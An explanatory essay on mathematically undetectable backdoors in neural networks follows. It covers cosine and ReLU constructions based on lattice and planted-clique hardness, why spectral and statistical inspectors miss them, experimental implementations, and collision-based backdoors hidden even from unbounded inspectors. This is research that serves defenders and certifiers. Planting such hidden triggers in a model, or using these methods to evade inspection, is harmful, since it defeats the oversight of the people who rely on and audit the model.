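Cryptographers already had distributions that look random but contain a secret. One of them comes from *Learning With Errors* (LWE), a problem about noisy linear equations. Someone picks a secret vector $s$ of whole numbers and publishes many random vectors $a$. With each $a$, they also publish the remainder when $\langle a,s\rangle$ plus a small error is divided by a fixed number $q$. Linear algebra would recover $s$ if there were no errors, but with them nobody knows an efficient way even to tell the published values from random ones.

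Joan Bruna, Oded Regev, Min Jae Song and Yi Tang introduced a version with real numbers in 2021, called *Continuous Learning With Errors* (CLWE). Its secret is a direction in $k$-dimensional space, given by a vector $u$ of length 1. Each sample consists of a Gaussian vector $y$ and a number

$$z=\gamma\langle y,u\rangle+e \pmod 1,$$

where $e$ is a small Gaussian error with standard deviation $\beta$, and "mod 1" discards whole turns. The task is to tell these samples from pairs in which $z$ is simply a random number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma=20$, a vector whose component along $u$ is 0.337 gives 6.74 turns, so $z$ is about 0.74. A component of 0.362 gives 7.24 turns and a $z$ of about 0.24. Someone who knows $u$ can check this pattern immediately, but even a small mistake about $u$ makes the fractions look random.

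Bruna and colleagues proved that, for $\gamma\ge 2\sqrt k$ and errors that are not too small, an efficient algorithm for this problem would give efficient quantum algorithms for two old lattice problems. GapSVP is the problem of deciding whether a lattice's shortest nonzero vector is below a given length or longer than that by at least a certain factor. SIVP is the problem of finding a full set of linearly independent lattice vectors, the longest of which is within a certain factor of the shortest possible. Both factors are polynomial in the dimension. The backdoor theorem assumes that at least one of these problems has no efficient quantum algorithm.

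The resulting lattice algorithm would work on every lattice. So as long as some lattices are hard, random CLWE samples are hard too, and the attacker doesn't risk accidentally choosing easy ones. That risk ruled out satisfiable formulas as a way of hiding backdoors in obfuscated networks.

For the backdoor, Goldwasser and colleagues need only the vectors $y$ for which $z$ is close to one half, not the numbers $z$ themselves. For these vectors, $\gamma\langle y,u\rangle$ is close to a half-integer such as $-0.5$ or $3.5$, so they lie in thin parallel layers through the bell curve. Researchers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes". The proof for CLWE also applies to this distribution, so no efficient algorithm can tell a collection of such vectors from ordinary Gaussian ones.

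The layers are hard to see because they are so close together. In 100 dimensions with $\gamma=20$, they are 0.05 apart. If an inspector looks along a direction three degrees off the secret one, the other coordinates blur the picture by about 0.05, which erases the layers. The probability that a random direction is within three degrees of the secret one is less than $10^{-126}$. Some strategies are better than guessing, but the lattice proof is the reason to think that none of them is efficient.

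### Half a turn for every unit

The attacker uses pancake vectors as the first-layer weights. The backdoor key is $\kappa=\gamma u$, and Activate simply adds it to the input. For a unit with weights $g$ and phase $b$,

$$\cos\bigl(2\pi(\langle g,x+\kappa\rangle+b)\bigr)=\cos\bigl(2\pi(\langle g,x\rangle+b)+2\pi\langle g,\kappa\rangle\bigr).$$

Since $\langle g,\kappa\rangle$ is close to a half-integer, the phase of each cosine shifts by a whole number of turns plus about half a turn, which reverses the cosine's sign. This happens in every unit, so the weighted sum of the units also changes sign, whatever output weights training found.

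Here is an example with two input values, three units and the key $\kappa=(1,2)$. The original input is $x=(0.2,0.4)$ and the trigger is $(1.2,2.4)$.

| Weights $g$ | Phase $b$ | $\langle g,\kappa\rangle$ | Cosine at $x$ | Cosine at $x+\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0.5,\ 0.5)$ | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.809 | −0.809 |
| $(-0.7,\ 0.1)$ | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.309 | −0.309 |
| $(1.1,\ -0.3)$ | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.809 | 0.809 |

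In the first row, the change moves the hand one and a half turns, from $0.3+0.6=0.9$ to $1.8+0.6=2.4$. With output weights 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, the vote goes from 0.478 to −0.478, and the label flips.

The actual pancakes have some thickness, so the half-turns are not exact. If $\langle g,\kappa\rangle$ in the first row were 1.51, the new cosine would be −0.844 and the vote −0.499, which still gives the flipped label. Small errors in many units can add up, but if each inner product is within $\tau$ of a half-integer and the vector of output weights has length 1, the total error in the vote is at most of order $\tau\sqrt m$. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore assume that the clean vote on valid inputs always differs from zero by at least a tiny margin, and the attacker makes the pancakes thin enough to keep the error below that margin.

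### The size of the change and the proof

The key described so far changes every input value. To change fewer of them, the attacker hides the pancakes in $k$ randomly chosen coordinates and fills the rest of each weight vector with ordinary Gaussian numbers. The key is then nonzero only in those $k$ coordinates, and its length is $2\sqrt k$.

In the theorem, $k$ can be $d^{1/c}$ for any constant $c$. If at least one of the two lattice problems is hard for quantum computers, the backdoor is white-box undetectable with respect to random Fourier features, for every data distribution. Activate changes at most $d^{1/c}$ input values and moves the input a distance of $2d^{1/2c}$. The result also holds if the output layer is trained with a method designed to produce certifiably robust linear rules.

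The proof shows that any inspector who can detect the backdoor can be used to solve the pancake problem. Suppose we must decide whether $m$ given vectors are Gaussian or pancakes. We use them as first-layer weights, train the output layer in the normal way and give the network to the inspector. The network is clean if the vectors are Gaussian and backdoored if they are pancakes, so we can use the inspector's verdict to classify the vectors with exactly the same advantage.

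The supplier can also show the inspector the training data, because the backdoored network was trained on them. Revealing the training randomness adds nothing new, because it consists mainly of the first-layer weights, which the inspector can already see. So the backdoor stays hidden even if the supplier publishes everything except the key. If a bank demanded a mathematical proof that the supplier ran the prescribed procedure on the prescribed data, the proof would not rule out the backdoor unless it also covered where the random numbers came from.

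At any fixed input size, though, a smaller change leaves the backdoor less well hidden. With $d=10{,}000$ input values, $c=4$ gives a key with ten nonzero entries and a length of 6.3, while $c=2$ gives 100 nonzero entries and a length of 20. The hardness proof depends on $k$, the number of nonzero entries, because the other coordinates are plain noise. Lattice problems in ten dimensions are easy. As a rough comparison, the smallest version of ML-KEM, a lattice-based encryption standard, works in 512 dimensions. A key with 512 nonzero entries has a length of about 45. For a colour picture with 150,528 values, that is still much less than $\sqrt d\approx388$, the distance that Goldwasser and colleagues associate with natural adversarial examples.

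Whether such a change is small in practice also depends on the scale of the inputs. Each affected value typically changes by about 2. The theorem allows any real vector as input, but a change of 2 is impossible in a picture whose brightness values run from 0 to 1.

### The same idea with ReLU units

Goldwasser and colleagues give a second construction for the *rectified linear unit* (ReLU), which outputs $\max(0,\langle g,x\rangle)$. ReLUs are far more common in modern networks than the cosine. The clean network again has random Gaussian weights in its hidden layer. It averages the outputs of the $m$ units and outputs 1 if the average exceeds a threshold learned in training.

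In the backdoored network, the weights vary slightly more along one secret direction $\nu$ than along any other:

$$g\sim\mathcal N\bigl(0,\ I+\theta\,\nu\nu^{\top}\bigr).$$

The vector $\nu$ has length 1 and fewer than about $\sqrt d$ nonzero entries. The random weights have variance $1+\theta$ along $\nu$ and 1 in every direction perpendicular to it. The keyholder activates the backdoor by adding $\lambda\nu$ to the input.

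If $Z$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of $\max(0,Z)$ is $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $0.4\sigma$. Ordinary inputs have length 1 here, so their average is about 0.40. With $\theta=0.5$, $\lambda=3$ and an input at right angles to $\nu$, the variance rises to $1+9\times1.5=14.5$ and the average to about 1.52, far above any sensible threshold for ordinary inputs. The backdoor can turn a refusal into an approval, but not the reverse.

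This construction is much more of a toy than the first. The clean average is close to 0.40 for every input of length 1, so the threshold has to separate the classes by tiny deviations. Any step that lengthens the input also raises the average, with or without the key. In the example, a step of length 3 in another direction perpendicular to the input gives an average of about 1.26. The keyholder's step raises the average somewhat more, but an outsider's step would also cross the threshold. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to optimise the construction and present it as a sign that their approach is general.

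The ReLU network's backdoor is undetectable if the *planted clique* problem is hard, whereas the cosine network relies on a lattice assumption. The connection is through principal component analysis (PCA), which looks for the directions in which data vary most. *Sparse PCA* looks for such a direction among those with few nonzero entries, and detecting a weak one is at least as hard as planted clique. That problem starts with a random graph, where each pair of $n$ points is joined with probability one half. The largest group of points that are all joined to one another has only about $2\log_2 n$ members, but someone may secretly add a larger group by joining every pair within it. It is conjectured that no efficient algorithm can tell whether this has happened if the group's size grows more slowly than $\sqrt n$.

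### Why spectral detectors fail

Spectral detectors look for a direction in which a network's internal values vary more than expected. Brandon Tran, Jerry Li and Aleksander Madry proposed one in 2018 for backdoors that attackers plant by corrupting the training data. The corrupted examples tend to stand out along such a direction. A defender might try the same analysis on the first-layer weights.

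A variance test does not detect the pancakes, because slicing a bell curve into many thin, evenly spaced layers leaves its variance almost unchanged. For a key with ten nonzero entries, the variance along the secret direction differs from 1 by less than $10^{-300}$, while an inspector who estimates it from 1,200 weight vectors is typically off by about 0.04.

Other simple averages have the same problem. Before Bruna and colleagues connected CLWE to lattices, researchers had shown that statistical-query algorithms, which learn about data only through averages over samples, need more than polynomial effort on closely related problems. An inspector with unlimited time could detect the tampering from polynomially many samples, so the evidence is present in the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues take this gap between the samples and the computation needed as evidence that whole families of techniques,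 including spectral ones, may fail. The statistical-query lower bounds don't cover every algorithm, and for the rest the argument depends on the connection to lattices.

The ReLU network's weights do have extra variance in one direction, but sampling noise hides it. With as many units as input values, the measured variance of clean weights ranges from near 0 to about 4, depending on the direction, so a true variance of 1.5 does not stand out. If $\theta$ is well above $\sqrt{d/m}$, however, an ordinary spectral test can detect the secret direction. The attacker therefore has to keep either the extra variance or the number of units small.

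### A working version

For four years the cosine backdoor had no reference implementation. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built one in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, using two general-purpose Python libraries and no special cryptographic software. They wanted to know whether the attack requires specialist tools or only ordinary programming skill.

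The main test used 64 input values, a key with ten nonzero entries, 1,200 units and 6,000 training examples. The backdoored network was 68.8% accurate and the clean one 68.4%. Adding the key flipped 86.9% of predictions, while adding a random fake key flipped 48.9%. A change of this size moves each cosine to a more or less unrelated value, so even a fake key flips about half of the labels. The real key is therefore less special than its flip rate makes it seem, and outsiders can do even better without it.

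According to the theorem, the key should flip every valid input. Collins and colleagues traced the shortfall to layers that were too thick. Their software had allowed inner products to be up to 0.1 away from a half-integer. Multiplying this by $\sqrt{1200}$ gives a possible error of 3.46 in the vote, which can easily exceed the margin. With a tolerance of 0.001, the possible error is 0.035, and the flip rate rose to between 99.8% and 99.9%. The flip rate was at least 99.9% across ten combinations of settings, with keys of 5 to 40 entries among 64 to 128 input values.

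They also ran six statistical checks, three on the weights and three on the networks' behaviour, and none found a significant difference between backdoored and clean networks. To make sure the checks were not too weak, they repeated them on pairs of clean networks and again found no significant difference. But this comparison measures false alarms, and testing the strength of the checks would require a backdoor that they ought to catch. The theory already predicts that general-purpose checks of this sort will find nothing, so these results are little evidence of what a determined inspector could find.

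The sizes are a bigger problem. Collins and colleagues expected keys with more nonzero entries to be easier to detect, and were reassured when their tests showed no such trend. In the 2022 proof, more nonzero entries make detection harder, because the underlying lattice problem has more dimensions. Their smallest key has five nonzero entries among 64 input values, so there are only about 7.6 million ways to choose the positions. For each choice, an inspector would have to search through directions in five-dimensional space. A patient inspector could probably find that key by brute force. Collins and colleagues warn against treating their parameters as cryptographically meaningful.

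The experiment confirms that the mechanism works and that an ordinary programmer could build it. It provides no evidence about hardness, and it did not test inspectors who adapt their queries to earlier answers.

### Whether the assumptions still hold

Results found by AI raised new doubts about the security of lattice cryptography in 2026. On 30 November, Anthropic published four mathematical papers on lattice cryptography, all based on results from an internal research version of its Claude model. One paper gives a quantum algorithm for certain *structured* lattices, which repeat the same algebraic pattern and allow faster encryption. The algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, roughly $n^{\log n}$, which grows only slightly faster than a polynomial.

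The *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), explains that the attack would take vastly more computation against today's structured-lattice standards than older attacks that are already infeasible. Even $2^{1000}$ quantum operations would be far too few. A footnote mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time. These use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how hard logical puzzles are.

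The backdoor theorem assumes only that problems on unstructured lattices are hard. Anthropic reported no better attack on these problems, quantum or classical. CIRG adds that other results in the collection strengthen the theoretical basis of cryptography built on unstructured lattices. According to Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, three of the four papers support the security of lattice-based encryption. On balance, the assumption behind the cosine backdoor was slightly better supported after November.

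A second announcement caused some confusion. On 2 December the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026), by the anoni.net community, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI, in a joint statement, attributed the notice to separate, unpublished weaknesses in other cryptography. The companies did not name the algorithms but said the weaknesses do not affect the US post-quantum standards, two of which use lattices.

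In April 2024 the cryptographer Yilei Chen announced an efficient quantum algorithm for GapSVP with a polynomial factor, which would have undermined the assumed hardness of one of the two problems behind the theorem. Aaronson (2024), in *That IACR preprint*, called it an extremely big deal if correct, and soon added that Chen had withdrawn the claim because of a bug. Attacks at smaller sizes keep improving. *TAPAS* (Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI-powered attacks on LWE match or beat classical ones for some parameter settings.

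More often, though, the assumption holds and the construction built on it fails. Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, used AI agents to break eight published cryptographic constructions, most of them based on lattices. In each case the flaw was in the construction, not the underlying assumption. A backdoor with a five-entry key would fail in much the same way.

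Even an efficient algorithm for both lattice problems would not automatically give inspectors a detector, because the proof shows only that a detector could be used to solve lattice problems, not the reverse. The attacker would lose the guarantee of undetectability, but the backdoor might still go undetected. Collins and colleagues also point to later work that derives the hardness of CLWE directly from ordinary LWE, so the case for that hardness no longer depends only on the 2021 quantum argument. The November papers concern only lattices and have no direct bearing on planted clique or the ReLU construction.

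### One layer, and one leaked trigger

Both constructions apply to networks with one hidden layer whose weights stay at their random starting values. Most networks have many layers, and training normally adjusts all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether this kind of backdoor could work in such networks, although later researchers have extended the idea to pre-trained classifiers.

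Small changes to the weights can disrupt the half-turn. With a key of length 20, moving a unit's weights by 0.0125 along the secret direction shifts $\langle g,\kappa\rangle$ by a quarter turn, and the unit then no longer reliably changes sign. A typical weight has a size of about 1, so this is a change of around one percent.

The backdoor is also easy to copy, unlike the one based on digital signatures, because every trigger is the original input plus the same key. A customer of the bank's dishonest supplier who has the original and altered versions of one application can subtract the first from the second to obtain $\kappa$, then sell approvals to anyone. Collins and colleagues add that a client who keeps records of inputs might notice the same offset recurring.

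The leak would also make the backdoor detectable. Once the bank has $\kappa$, it can compute $\langle g_i,\kappa\rangle$ for every unit. In a clean network, about 2% of these numbers would fall within 0.01 of a half-integer. If nearly all of them do, the bank has proof that the supplier tampered with the weights.

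## Backdoors hidden even from unlimited computing power

The cosine backdoor leaves a pattern in the weights that an inspector with unlimited time could find. In a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues plant a backdoor that is hidden even from that inspector, because the backdoored weights follow almost the same distribution as clean ones. It also works in networks with many layers, where training may adjust every layer except the first. But it gives keyholders a different and weaker kind of control, in which the key lets them find a change to the input that barely affects the output.

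### Different inputs, nearly the same output

Most research on adversarial examples concerns networks that are too sensitive, so that a tiny change to the input flips the answer. A network can also be too insensitive. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) defined *invariance-based adversarial examples* as inputs altered enough to change a person's answer but not the network's. Fixing one problem can make the other worse. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports that a robust model agreed with human labellers on only 60% of such examples made by an algorithm and 12% of those made by hand.

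Bogdanov and colleagues use a definition that needs no human judge. Two different inputs $x$ and $x'$ are *$\delta$-colliding* for a network $M$ if

$$\|M(x')-M(x)\|\le\delta,$$

where the bars denote ordinary straight-line distance. For the bank's classifier this would mean little, since it has only two answers and countless pairs of applications share one. Collisions matter more in an *embedding* network, which turns each input into a list of numbers so that similar inputs get similar lists. Vaikuntanathan, in *Cryptography and AI*, gives the example of Apple's NeuralHash, a 2021 system for comparing photos on a phone with a database of known images. If a harmless photo had nearly the same embedding as an image in the database, the system could wrongly incriminate the phone's owner.

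### Three constraints on the network

The first layer must multiply the input by a matrix $A$ of independent Gaussian numbers that training does not change. The matrix has $m$ rows and $n$ columns, with $m$ smaller than $n$, so it compresses $n$ input values into $m$ numbers. Such random compression is a standard way to save parameters because it roughly preserves the distances between data points.

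The later layers can have any weights that training produces, as long as they don't stretch or shrink distances much. If they multiply every distance by a factor between $a$ and $b$, their distortion is $\beta=b/a$. The upper limit ensures that inputs that collide after the first layer still collide at the output. The lower limit keeps the later layers from creating easier collisions, because the proof could not rule out outsiders finding those.

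This second constraint excludes ordinary ReLUs, so the networks use leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative numbers by a small constant such as 0.01 rather than turning them into zero. The constraint also excludes any later layer that compresses its input again. A classifier with ten categories would probably need such a layer, so the theorem suits embeddings better than classifiers of this kind.

Finally, the inputs must be whole numbers from a bounded range, such as brightness values from 0 to 255. The backdoor's security depends on this restriction, which looks harmless because computers store all data with limited precision.

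### Backdoor strength

The key is a pattern $z$ of $n$ numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$, and Activate adds it to the input. *Backdoor strength* compares how closely outsiders and the keyholder can make two inputs collide:

$$\mathrm{bs}(M;z)=\frac{\min_{\mathrm{Adv}}\|M(x')-M(x)\|}{\max_{x}\|M(x+z)-M(x)\|}.$$

The numerator is the smallest output distance any efficient outsider can reach with full access to the weights and a free choice of both inputs. The denominator is the largest distance the keyholder has to accept. A strength of 1,000 means the outputs in the keyholder's worst collision are a thousand times closer together than those in an outsider's best. If the strength is below one, the key gives no guaranteed advantage.

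According to the main theorem, a trainer can modify any efficient training procedure that meets the three constraints so that it also outputs a key. The total variation distance between clean and backdoored networks is then

$$\epsilon=\tilde O\left(\sqrt{\frac mn}\right),$$

and, if certain lattice problems are hard, the strength is at least

$$\tilde\Omega\left(\frac{2^{n/m}}{\sqrt{nm}\;\beta}\right).$$

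The tildes hide logarithmic factors, and both formulas also omit constants. With $n=10{,}000$ input values and $m=100$ units, $\sqrt{m/n}$ is 0.1, so without those factors, even an inspector with unlimited computing power has an advantage of only about 10 percentage points. Including the logarithm, but not the constant, raises this to about 20 points. The strength is about $2^{100}/1000$, or $10^{27}$, divided by the distortion.

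The distortion can greatly reduce the guaranteed strength in deep networks, although *Backdoors in ML* (Vafa, 2026) lists "no hard depth constraint" among the result's features. Each layer of leaky ReLUs with the usual constant of 0.01 can multiply the distortion by 100. Ten such layers reduce the guaranteed strength by a factor of $10^{20}$, to about $10^7$, assuming that the weight matrices add no distortion. With fourteen layers, it falls below one.

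### Why random matrices contain collisions

In 1984, William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss proved that random compression approximately preserves the lengths of any fixed, finite set of vectors if $m$ is large enough for the size of the set. The guarantee requires choosing the vectors before seeing the matrix $A$. Anyone who sees $A$ first can use ordinary linear algebra to find a nonzero $x$ with $Ax=0$, which always exists when $n>m$.

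*Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* (Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) examines which restrictions on $x$ would stop this attack. Bounding the entries alone does not, because the attacker can scale $x$ down. Allowing only whole numbers does not either, because the attacker can scale $x$ up until rounding no longer matters. The attack fails only when both restrictions apply, because rounding then spoils the exact cancellation and the attacker has to search for bounded whole numbers that nearly cancel.

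For a single unit with the four weights 0.83, 1.41, −0.52 and 0.10, the signs $+,-,-,+$ give $0.83-1.41+0.52+0.10=0.04$. Adding this pattern of ones and minus ones to the input changes every input value but moves the unit's sum by only 0.04. With four weights, one can try all sixteen patterns. The backdoor needs a single pattern that barely changes the sum of any of the $m$ units.

Counting shows that such patterns exist. For a random pattern, each unit's sum is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sqrt n$, so it lands within $\kappa\sqrt n$ of zero with probability of about $0.8\kappa$ when $\kappa$ is small. All $m$ units do so with probability $(0.8\kappa)^m$, and there are $2^n$ patterns, so the expected number that work is

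$$2^n(0.8\kappa)^m.$$

If $\kappa=2.5\times2^{-n/m}$, this is about $2^m$. In the example with 10,000 input values, a clean matrix therefore has around $10^{30}$ patterns that bring all hundred sums within $2\times10^{-28}$ of zero. A typical pattern gives sums of around 100.

So the clean networks contain such collisions too, and a certifier that rejected every network with one would reject practically all of the honest networks. The dishonest trainer's only advantage is knowing where one of the collisions is.

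### Planting a collision

To gain that knowledge, the trainer first picks the pattern $z$ at random, then draws each unit's weights from the Gaussian distribution conditional on their sum with $z$ being tiny. This conditional distribution has a simple formula, so one draw per unit is enough. Redrawing the weights until the sum happened to be tiny would take more than $10^{29}$ attempts per unit in the example. Compared with ordinary Gaussian weights, each weight moves by about $1/\sqrt n$, or one hundredth. The rest of training follows the honest procedure.

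The resulting matrices are distributed slightly differently from honest ones. A matrix $A$ with more collisions can arise from more choices of $z$, so its probability is its honest probability scaled in proportion to its number of collisions, $N(A)$. Suppose there were only two possible matrices, equally likely under honest training, with 90 and 110 collisions. The backdoored procedure would produce them 45% and 55% of the time, and the total variation distance would be 0.05. If all matrices had the same number of collisions, the distance would be zero.

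Most of the proof shows that the number $N$ varies little. When $m$ is large but much smaller than $n$, the ratio $\mathbf E[N^2]/\mathbf E[N]^2$ exceeds one by at most about $(m/n)\log(n/m)$. The logarithm of this ratio is the Rényi divergence, a measure of distance that bounds the total variation distance. The variation comes mainly from pairs of patterns that are almost at right angles. Each of these pairs is only weakly related, but there are enormously many of them. Pairs of similar patterns contribute less, even though they tend to work or fail together.

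An ordinary inspector can detect some of the remaining difference. The weights in each backdoored unit have almost no component along $z$, so the sum of their squares is on average about one less than in a clean unit. In the example, the squares of all the weights add up to 1,000,000 on average in a clean matrix and 999,900 in a backdoored one, with a standard deviation of about 1,400. Checking whether the total is low gives an advantage of about 0.03, and Bogdanov and colleagues prove that no test beats this one by more than a constant and a logarithmic factor.

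An advantage of 0.03 on one network is nearly useless to the bank. But it shrinks only polynomially as the network grows, so it is not negligible in the cryptographic sense, and it adds up over many networks. If a supplier delivered 1,800 networks of this size with a freshly planted matrix in each, the average total would be three standard deviations below the value expected from clean networks. The cosine backdoor would pass that test at suitable sizes, because efficient inspectors have only a negligible advantage in detecting it.

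### Why finding a collision is hard

Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2025), in *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices*, showed that an efficient way of finding good collisions would solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. In a simplified version of the argument, someone has a set of long vectors that generate a lattice and wants to find a shorter vector in it. They draw random points from a wide Gaussian distribution and record only where each point falls within its cell of the lattice. If the distribution is wide enough, these positions look uniformly random for any lattice. They use the positions as the columns of a random matrix and run the collision finder on it.

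The finder returns signs that make the positions nearly cancel, so the same signed sum of the original points lies very close to a lattice point. That lattice point is short because the length of the sum depends on the width of the cloud, not on the length of the starting vectors. As with CLWE, random instances are therefore hard as long as the lattice problem is hard on some lattices.

Some collisions are smaller than a typical pattern by a factor of about $2^{n/m}$, but the best known efficient algorithms find only collisions that are smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt{n/m}$. In the example, these factors are $10^{30}$ and 10. Vafa and Vaikuntanathan proved that efficient algorithms cannot do substantially better if the lattice problems are hard. Their proof applies only when there are far more input values than units, and they leave open the case where the two grow in proportion.

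The hardness result concerns clean matrices, but the outsider faces a backdoored one, so the result does not apply directly. The bound on the Rényi divergence implies that any method succeeding on a fraction $p$ of backdoored networks must succeed on at least roughly $p^2$ of clean ones. Success on 1% of backdoored networks would therefore mean success on about 0.01% of clean ones, which is too much for a problem that is supposed to be hard. A small total variation distance would not be enough, because at a distance of 0.1 a method could work on a tenth of backdoored networks and on no clean ones.

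A fast lattice algorithm would remove the guarantee that the cosine backdoor is hidden. The backdoor described in this section would remain just as well hidden, but outsiders might be able to find equally good collisions, in honest networks as well as in backdoored ones.

### The 2022 backdoor by the same measure

For ordinary adversarial examples, a backdoor's strength can be measured as the smallest change an outsider needs divided by the change the keyholder makes. Bogdanov and colleagues put the strength of the 2022 cosine backdoor below one on this measure, because outsiders can succeed with a smaller change than the keyholder's.

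One way for an outsider to flip the label is to try a few short random steps. A step of length 0.5 typically rotates each unit's clock hand by about half a turn and flips the label about half the time, as did the much longer fake keys that Collins and colleagues tested. A key with ten nonzero entries has a length of 6.3, more than twelve times as long as such a step. The key is still more convenient, because the same change works on every valid input without trial runs.

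The criticism raises the question of what an attacker gains by planting the 2022 backdoor, though it doesn't affect the proof that the backdoor is undetectable. Vaikuntanathan, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, now lists it as an open problem whether classifiers can have white-box undetectable backdoors whose key gives its holder a real advantage.

The same trick with the weights can also produce collisions. *Backdoors in ML Models* (Choi and Wu, 2026) describes a version in which the key turns every clock hand by a whole number of turns instead of a whole number plus a half. Every cosine then stays the same, so the later layer receives the same values for the input and its triggered version. This version is still only computationally undetectable.

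### The experiments

Bogdanov and colleagues ran a small demonstration on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 greyscale pictures of clothing, each 28 by 28 pixels. The frozen first layer compressed each picture's 784 brightness values to 256 numbers, and a penalty during training kept the later layers from distorting distances too much. A linear classifier using the resulting embeddings was about 89% accurate, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. So a network can still learn something useful under these constraints, at least on an easy task.

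For the backdoor, they added a scaled-up version of $z$ to make the change more visible. They also made all the pictures greyer to keep every pixel within the permitted range, which lowered accuracy to about 86.5%. In their illustration, the embeddings of an ankle boot and its altered version are much closer than those of two different ankle boots.

At this size, however, the theorem guarantees nothing. The ratio $n/m$ is only about 3, so the formula gives a strength of about 0.02 even before dividing by the distortion. The corresponding value of $\sqrt{m/n}$ is 0.57, which would be too large to count as undetectable. The paper leaves precise estimates of the statistical distance at concrete sizes to future work.

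A second experiment tested how well outsiders can find collisions in a single layer with 100 input values, using three methods. The first method changes only the input value whose column of weights is shortest. The second goes through the columns one at a time and chooses each entry to keep the running total small. The third finds an exact solution to $Ax=0$ and rounds it. The table shows the size of $Az$ for the planted pattern and the size of the corresponding vector for each method's best attempt.

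| Units | Planted | Single column | Column by column | Rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1.6\times10^{-10}$ | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 20 | $2.6\times10^{-10}$ | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 30 | $3.3\times10^{-10}$ | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

The paper gives the strength as roughly a billion. The ratios in the table range from about 190 million to 390 million when measured against the best of the three methods.

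These planted collisions are far better than any that the theorem allows. With 10 units and 100 input values, fewer than one clean matrix in $10^{40}$ would contain a collision this good, so an inspector with unlimited time could recognise the backdoored matrix by searching every pattern. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that such backdoors may still be hidden from efficient inspectors, but they have not proved it. They ran a standard test of whether each row of weights looks Gaussian, and every row passed with a p-value above 0.1. This is weak evidence, because the test was applied to each row separately and did not use $z$. On clean weights, about one row in ten would fall below 0.1.

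The three methods are also simple. The experiments included LLL, the classic algorithm for finding short lattice vectors, but only with up to 50 input values. With 50 inputs and 15 units, LLL failed to find the planted pattern as long as $\kappa$ was at least $10^{-5}$. According to the paper, rounding errors should defeat LLL in larger cases, but lattice software can use more precise arithmetic, and cryptanalysts have stronger algorithms such as BKZ. A hundred dimensions is small by cryptanalysts' standards. The billionfold advantage is therefore only over simple methods, and a serious lattice attack could well reduce it.

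### What the keyholder can do with a collision

The keyholder can find a colliding partner for any input, but that partner is always the original plus a small multiple of the same pattern, $z$. In an ordinary photo, changing every brightness value by one is invisible, and a good network *should* give both versions nearly the same embedding. Larger multiples add visible noise. Vaikuntanathan describes the result as producing unrelated images with very close embeddings, which seems stronger than what the theorem proves. To frame a phone's owner, an attacker would need a harmless photo that differs from an image in the database by almost exactly a multiple of $z$.

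The keyholder also cannot choose the output. In the loan example, they could alter an application without changing the network's assessment of it, which might help the altered form pass a check for duplicates, but they could not turn a refusal into an approval. As with the cosine backdoor, anyone who sees both an input and its altered version can subtract one from the other to get the key.

Ordinary computer arithmetic limits the strength further. The proof allows weights with as many digits as necessary, but networks commonly store them with about seven significant digits or fewer. In the example with 10,000 input values, rounding to seven digits would typically shift each unit's sum with $z$ by around two millionths, far more than a planted value of $10^{-28}$. The collision would still be much closer than what an outsider gets by changing a single input value by one, which moves each sum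 by about 1, but the advantage would drop from about $10^{27}$ to roughly a million.

The frozen first layer is the main obstacle to applying the theorem to current models. Bogdanov and colleagues suspect that other compressing matrices would work as well as Gaussian ones, but they have no proof.

They also suggest a benign use for the backdoor, which is to prove who trained a model. The trainer keeps $z$ secret and reveals it if ownership is disputed. Anyone can then run the network on $z$ and on a list of zeros, and check that the two outputs are nearly equal. No one else could have produced such a $z$ efficiently, even with all the weights. This proof works only once, because it reveals $z$. A zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that someone knows a secret without disclosing it, would let the trainer prove ownership repeatedly.

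The check works no matter how the later layers were produced, as long as they meet the constraints, because the collision happens in the first layer. The mark would therefore survive if someone copied the model and retrained everything after that layer. For the same reason, the mark proves only who generated the first layer. If a rival reused that layer and honestly trained the rest, the original trainer could still claim the model.

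## What undetectable backdoors rule out for mathematical proofs about a network

A bank that cannot detect backdoors might ask for a mathematical proof that no small change to a loan application changes the network's decision. Such a proof would rule out both backdoor triggers and natural adversarial examples, whoever trained the network. Goldwasser and colleagues call undetectable backdoors a "significant theoretical roadblock" to such proofs. Their argument is correct, but it matters only if clean networks are robust, and in their main white-box example they probably are not.

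### Turning a certifier into a detector

Practically every classifier that uses both labels gives different labels to some pair of neighbouring inputs, so the claim "no small change flips the label" is false if it covers all possible inputs. A useful version specifies which inputs it covers, such as a thousand real applications, and the largest permitted change $\gamma$.

Suppose an efficient, sound certifier $C$ reads a network and either approves or rejects this claim. In a backdoored network, every application has a trigger within distance $\gamma$, so the claim is false and $C$ must reject it. An inspector can therefore run $C$ and flag every network that $C$ rejects. This catches all backdoored networks, and the inspector's advantage is

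$$\Pr[C\text{ rejects }\tilde h]-\Pr[C\text{ rejects }h]=1-\Pr[C\text{ rejects }h]=\Pr[C\text{ approves }h].$$

The advantage equals the rate at which $C$ approves clean networks. If the backdoor is undetectable, that rate is negligible, so $C$ rejects almost every clean network, including the robust ones. This follows from the definitions of soundness and undetectability, regardless of how the backdoor works.

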